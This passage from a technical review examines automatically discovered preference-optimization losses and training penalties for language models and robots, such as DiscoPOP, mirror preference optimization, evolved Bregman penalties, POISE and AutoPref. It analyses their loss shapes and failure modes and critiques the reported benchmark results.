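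With $\beta = 0.05$, the loss has a local minimum at $\rho = -2.37$ and a local maximum at $\rho = 1.44$. (Lu and colleagues' appendix gives these numbers as scaled margins, but they match the formula only as unscaled ones.) Every margin starts training at zero, between the two, so the first update pushes every pair in the wrong direction, toward the minimum. If a pair settled there, the policy's odds of the chosen response against the rejected one would be about one-eleventh of the reference's.

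The lowest point of the expected loss can still be on the correct side. If 75% of judges prefer one response, it is at $v = 1.33$, compared with 1.10 for DPO. Training may never reach that point, but at $\beta = 0.05$ the hump between the two turning points spans only 3.8 units of $\rho$. For two responses of 200 tokens each, changing the log-probabilities by 0.01 per token moves the margin by 4. Ordinary variation between updates can therefore carry pairs across the hump, after which the loss pushes them in the right direction.

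On the film reviews, 92.4% of the training pairs were to the right of the hump, 6.2% were to the left of the local minimum, and 1.35% were in between. Lu and colleagues suggest that the local minimum catches noisy pairs. The sentiment scores of the two reviews in a pair differed by 0.98 on average for the pairs in between, compared with 3.9 for the rest.

They seem to have swapped the averages for the two outer groups in their table, since only the reverse assignment reproduces the overall average. After correction, the average difference is 4.09 to the right of the hump and 1.14 to the left of the minimum. Ambiguous pairs have low margins, as they probably would under DPO, and the pairs between the turning points are only slightly more ambiguous than those further left, so this is weak evidence that the hump is useful.

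The upward slope exists only because gradients flow through the blending weight. If the code treated that weight as a constant during each update, the loss would always push the margin up, with a gradient weight of 0.75 at zero margin. Training both versions would show whether the hump helps or whether the model succeeds in spite of it.

### Failures at extreme values of β

On film reviews, DiscoPOP had trouble converging when $\beta$ was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. The search had used only $\beta = 0.05$. In GPT-4's original code, the blending weight was $\sigma(\rho)$, without $\beta$. Lu and colleagues later rewrote it as $\sigma(v/\tau)$ with $\tau = 0.05$, which gives the same loss at $\beta = 0.05$ and makes the loss's shape depend on $v$ alone. The turning points lie at fixed values of $v$, about −0.119 and 0.072, so their positions in $\rho$ depend on $\beta$.

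| $\beta$ | Local minimum, $\rho$ | Local maximum, $\rho$ | Outcome on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | Mostly negative reviews |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | Trains normally |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | Loss spikes, then invalid outputs |

At $\beta = 0.01$, the policy has to raise $\rho$ five times as much to cross the hump. For a pair at the local minimum, the odds have shifted towards the rejected response by a factor of about 140,000. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation that training was stuck there.

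They attribute the failure at high $\beta$ to large gradients on the hump. But the slope there with respect to $v$ never exceeds about 0.82, while DPO's slope approaches 1 on badly misjudged pairs. Numerical overflow is another possible cause. In the usual 32-bit format, $e^{-v}$ becomes infinite once $v$ falls below about −89. The sigmoid weight is then zero, and zero times infinity gives an invalid number. At $\beta = 2.5$ this happens at a margin of −36, whereas at $\beta = 0.05$ it would take a margin below −1,700.

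The rewritten formula also has the hump at values of $\beta$ where GPT-4's original formula does not. The original's slope at zero is positive only for $\beta$ below about 0.10.

### Mirror preference optimization

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, search a family of losses with theoretical limits built in. They replace RLHF's KL penalty with a Bregman divergence whose generator is a sum of one-variable functions, one term for each response. If $m$ is the derivative of that function, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

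$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[m(\pi(y|x)) - m(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))\big] + c(x)$$

The constant cancels within a pair, and setting $m(p) = \log p$ recovers the log-ratio. Like f-DPO's scores, $m$ must fall to minus infinity as $p$ goes to zero.

An increasing outer function $g$ then acts on the difference between the two scores. It plays the part of GPO's loss shape with the sign reversed. This is mirror preference optimization (MPO), named after mirror descent, an optimization method that measures step sizes with Bregman divergences. A one-stage version drops the reference and adds a supervised term with its own increasing function $\psi$:

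$$\mathcal{L} = -\psi(\pi(y_w|x)) - \lambda\,g\big(m(\pi(y_w|x)) - m(\pi(y_l|x))\big)$$

With $\psi = \log$, $g = \log\sigma$ and $m$ as the log-odds, this is ORPO.

Each of $g$, $\psi$ and $m$ is a neural network with one layer of 126 hidden units. The weights cannot be negative, and every unit computes an increasing function, such as a cube, an exponential or a hyperbolic tangent. The whole network is therefore increasing, which rules out a loss with a hump like DiscoPOP's. Each network also has an added logarithm or log-odds term, which keeps DPO and ORPO in the search space.

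The search uses evolution strategies, a method that needs only the final score of each trained agent. Let $\zeta$ stand for all the parameters of the loss and $F(\zeta)$ for the reward of an agent trained with it. The gradient estimate is

$$\nabla F(\zeta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\frac{\epsilon}{2\delta}\big(F(\zeta+\delta\epsilon) - F(\zeta-\delta\epsilon)\big)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random direction and $\delta$ a small step. If the loss at $\zeta+\delta\epsilon$ produces a better agent than the loss at $\zeta-\delta\epsilon$, the parameters move towards the former. Each update uses 128 random directions, so the program trains 256 agents and tests each on 100 episodes. Language models would be far too expensive for this, so Alfano and colleagues searched on simulated robots.

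### A robot that must spare one leg

In the main task, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator that can already walk has to learn to walk without using one of its legs. The original agent scores 1,700 on this task, and an agent trained directly for it scores 3,900. The preference data consist of 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, usually one from each agent, though in a "mixed" dataset both can come from the same agent. A simulated Bradley–Terry judge labels the pairs, and in the noisy datasets a fixed share of the labels is reversed at random.

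The table gives average rewards over 25 trained agents. CPO combines a supervised term with a DPO-like loss that has no reference policy.

| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,049 | 2,344 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 1,519 | 2,766 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 3,162 | 1,133 | 2,937 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 2,314 | −3,828 | 3,117 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,967 | 2,000 | 2,322 |
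| LPO | 3,774 | 3,617 | 1,569 | 2,841 |
| MPO, logistic $g$, found with 10% flipped | 3,789 | 3,813 | 3,279 | 3,210 |
| MPO, learned $g$, found with 30% flipped | 3,931 | 3,834 | 3,417 | 3,244 |
| MPO, learned $g$, found on mixed data | 3,560 | 3,371 | 2,681 | 3,627 |

With 30% of labels flipped, no existing loss clearly beat supervised training on the chosen walks, and SimPO, which has no supervised stage or term, failed completely. The loss the search found at this noise level kept most of its performance and also did well on the other datasets. It had an advantage because the true reward on the same task guided the search, although Alfano and colleagues also tuned the existing losses separately for each dataset.

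When $g$ was fixed as $\log\sigma$, the search rediscovered known methods, with the one-stage version always arriving at a form of CPO and the two-stage version at DPO. The built-in logarithms made these losses easy to reach, but the search stayed close to them even though it could have moved away. The largest gains in the heavy-noise and mixed settings came from learning $g$.

The rediscovered versions of CPO had a small supervised weight and a large $\beta$ on noisy data, and the opposite on mixed data. Alfano and colleagues take this as confirmation that supervised terms protect against noise. The small supervised weight on noisy data would suggest the reverse, although a large $\beta$ also makes the preference term shrink sooner once a pair is ranked correctly.

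With a learned $g$, the updates grow as the policy separates a pair better, whereas DPO's updates shrink. The loss found at 30% noise relies almost entirely on the supervised term when the policy favours the rejected walk. This limits the influence of reversed labels, as the Savage loss does.

Linear preference optimization (LPO) is a hand-designed loss for testing whether it helps to keep training on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The loss is $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w|x) + \log\pi(y_l|x)$, which is SLiC-HF with an infinite threshold. Its preference weights never shrink, and it has no minimum. LPO still beat every existing method on clean and lightly noisy data, presumably because training stopped after 12 passes.

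### From the robot to language models

The losses discovered with a logistic $g$ performed about as well as CPO on language models, as their form would suggest. The losses with a learned $g$, which had performed best on the robot, did poorly. Alfano and colleagues suspect that these losses overfit to the robot task, where the data cover most situations. On the robot, the networks also received only log-probabilities between about −14 and −8, and their shape was irregular outside that range. The log-probabilities of whole responses, such as the −40 and −39 in the example pair, lie far outside it.

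What Alfano and colleagues carried over instead was a hand-built loss, temporally aware MPO (TA-MPO):

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\pi(y_w|x) - \alpha\log\sigma\big(\beta[\log\pi(y_w|x)-\log\pi(y_l|x)]-\gamma\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from about 0 to 1 during training, so the loss changes gradually from supervised fine-tuning to a preference loss like SimPO's. The three schedules for $\alpha$ are $t$, $t^2$ and $\sigma(20(t-0.75))$, where $t$ is the completed fraction of training. The third schedule keeps $\alpha$ below 0.05 for the first 60% of training and above 0.95 for the final 10%.

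The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, judged by Llama-3.1-70B, with length-controlled rates in parentheses. The headings give the base model and the preference dataset.

| Loss | Gemma 7B, DPO-Mix | Gemma 7B, Capybara | Mistral 7B, DPO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.7% (31.0%) | 37.9% (32.8%) | 32.8% (29.5%) |
| SimPO | 32.5% (25.8%) | 27.3% (23.6%) | 28.1% (22.6%) |
| TA-MPO, $t$ | 31.5% (25.0%) | 34.2% (30.0%) | 39.6% (30.4%) |
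| TA-MPO, $t^2$ | 27.8% (23.2%) | 33.4% (29.6%) | 36.6% (27.7%) |
| TA-MPO, sigmoid | 35.4% (29.1%) | 39.4% (33.8%) | 41.6% (30.6%) |

With the sigmoid schedule, TA-MPO had the highest raw win rate in all three cases. After correction for length, it led DPO by about one point in two cases and trailed it by two points in the third.

Different learning rates make the comparison harder to interpret. The DPO and SimPO runs used three passes of supervised learning and one pass on preferences, close to the split in the sigmoid schedule. But their learning rate on preferences was $5\times10^{-7}$, while TA-MPO used $5\times10^{-5}$ throughout. TA-MPO's lead could come from that hundredfold difference as much as from the gradual change.

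The ranking of schedules also did not transfer from the robot to language models. On all four datasets in the table of robot results, $t^2$ did best, $t$ came second and the sigmoid was worst. The order was reversed in all three language-model experiments. The advice to combine supervised and preference terms did transfer. Adding a supervised term to SimPO with $\gamma = 1$ raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate from 25.5% to 28.3% on Capybara, and from 25.4% to 26.6% on DPO-Mix.

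### Evolved penalties for reasoning

In *Beyond KL Divergence*, Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) ran a similar search directly on a language model. They replaced the KL penalty in a version of GRPO with other Bregman divergences and trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python tasks (MBPP). One penalty was the squared distance between the policy's and the reference's next-token probabilities. Squared distance is usable here because single tokens, unlike whole responses, often have sizeable probabilities. The other penalties came from small neural networks with either random or evolved parameters.

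| Penalty | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.7% | 58.3% | 53.5% |
| KL | 81.2% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| Squared distance | 86.7% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Random network | 85.1% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| Evolved network | 85.5% | 60.8% | 60.7% |

The hand-designed squared penalty was best on mathematics. Evolution improved on random parameters by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MBPP, and required 180 training runs for each task. It estimated a gradient for 380 parameters from only 12 candidates per step. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in training, both networks did worse than KL.

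A random network performed almost as well as the evolved one, so it is unclear how much the penalty mattered. The penalty coefficient was 0.0001 for the networks and 0.01 for KL. The scales of different divergences are not directly comparable, but the network penalties may have restrained the policy less than KL did. Runs with a weaker KL penalty, or none, would test this.

Yuan and colleagues see more consistent results as the main benefit of evolution, since the standard deviation on MBPP fell from 0.6 to 0.2. But each figure comes from three runs, and if the true standard deviations were equal, chance would produce a ratio this large about one time in five.

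### Agents that design training objectives

In later searches, language models do more than write a formula. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents POISE, a system in which agents based on Gemini 3 Pro propose changes to GRPO, implement them, check the code against the proposal, and analyze each result. An archive links every algorithm to its parent. To choose which algorithm to develop next, the system weighs each candidate's current score against an estimate of how good its descendants might become. The best algorithm descended from a variant that scored 3.6 points below GRPO.

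The system evaluated 64 algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The best one raised a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. Of the 4.6-point gain, 3.3 points come from AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition where the model solved 13 problems instead of 8 when allowed 32 attempts at each. The weighted average also guided the search, so the best score is biased upward, as in the DiscoPOP search.

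The winner's main mechanism is also less new than its description. Xia and colleagues credit "analytic-variance scaling", which divides each advantage by

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_i R_i^2 - \mu^2}$$

where $R_i$ are the rewards of the $G$ responses to a prompt and $\mu$ is their average. This is the ordinary standard deviation of the group, which GRPO already uses. It was a change from the parent algorithm, which scaled by the whole batch. The differences from GRPO itself are a minimum value for the divisor, a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers, a lower entropy coefficient, and the exclusion of invalid answers from the group's statistics.

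In a second search, the agents were told to shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy. Four of ten new variants produced shorter answers and a higher average score than GRPO. The best variant cut length by 29% and scored 51.7 on average by rewarding brevity only for correct answers, and mainly on prompts the model usually solved.

A fairer test would evaluate the final algorithm on data that the search never used. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator of tasks with this kind of test in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. An agent develops an algorithm, such as a loss or an optimizer, on some datasets, and the final evaluation uses others hidden from the agent until it has finished. They tested three open models from 2025. The standard human-designed algorithms had a higher Elo rating than any of the agents, and their lead over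 the best agent grew from 98 points on the visible datasets to 146 on the hidden ones. Goldie and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. The tests do not cover current models, which are much better at writing code.

The clearest success so far is outside language modelling. *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for preference losses that train a network to solve routing and scheduling problems. The network proposes several solutions to a problem, and in each pair the one with the lower objective value counts as preferred. These values are exact, so the search doesn't depend on a judge model. It tests each candidate loss on both an untrained and a partly trained network, to avoid losses that help only at the start of training.

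Candidates must also pass several checks before training. One requires that swapping the preferred and rejected solutions reverse the signs of the gradients. DiscoPOP's loss would fail this check for pairs whose scaled margin has an absolute value between about 0.072 and 0.119, because the gradients keep the same signs after the swap. It would pass at a margin of zero, where the signs reverse but are wrong both before and after the swap. However, it would fail GPO's condition on the slope at zero.

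The search first looks for a loss on single pairs, then fixes that loss and looks for a rule that weights the pairs. For the travelling salesman problem, it found a logistic loss whose input is cut off at both ends. When two tours differ greatly in length, the loss is less steep, but the weighting rule gives the pair more weight. On problems with 100 cities, the resulting tours were on average 0.09% longer than the optimum, compared with 0.17% for a plain logistic loss. On problems with 1,000 cities, a size not used in the search, they were 9.4% longer, compared with 10.6%. The discovered objectives beat the hand-designed ones in all twelve combinations of problem type and size. In a separate comparison on 100 cities, the new loss alone shortened tours by 0.0039 units, the new weighting alone by 0.0011, and the two together by 0.0067.
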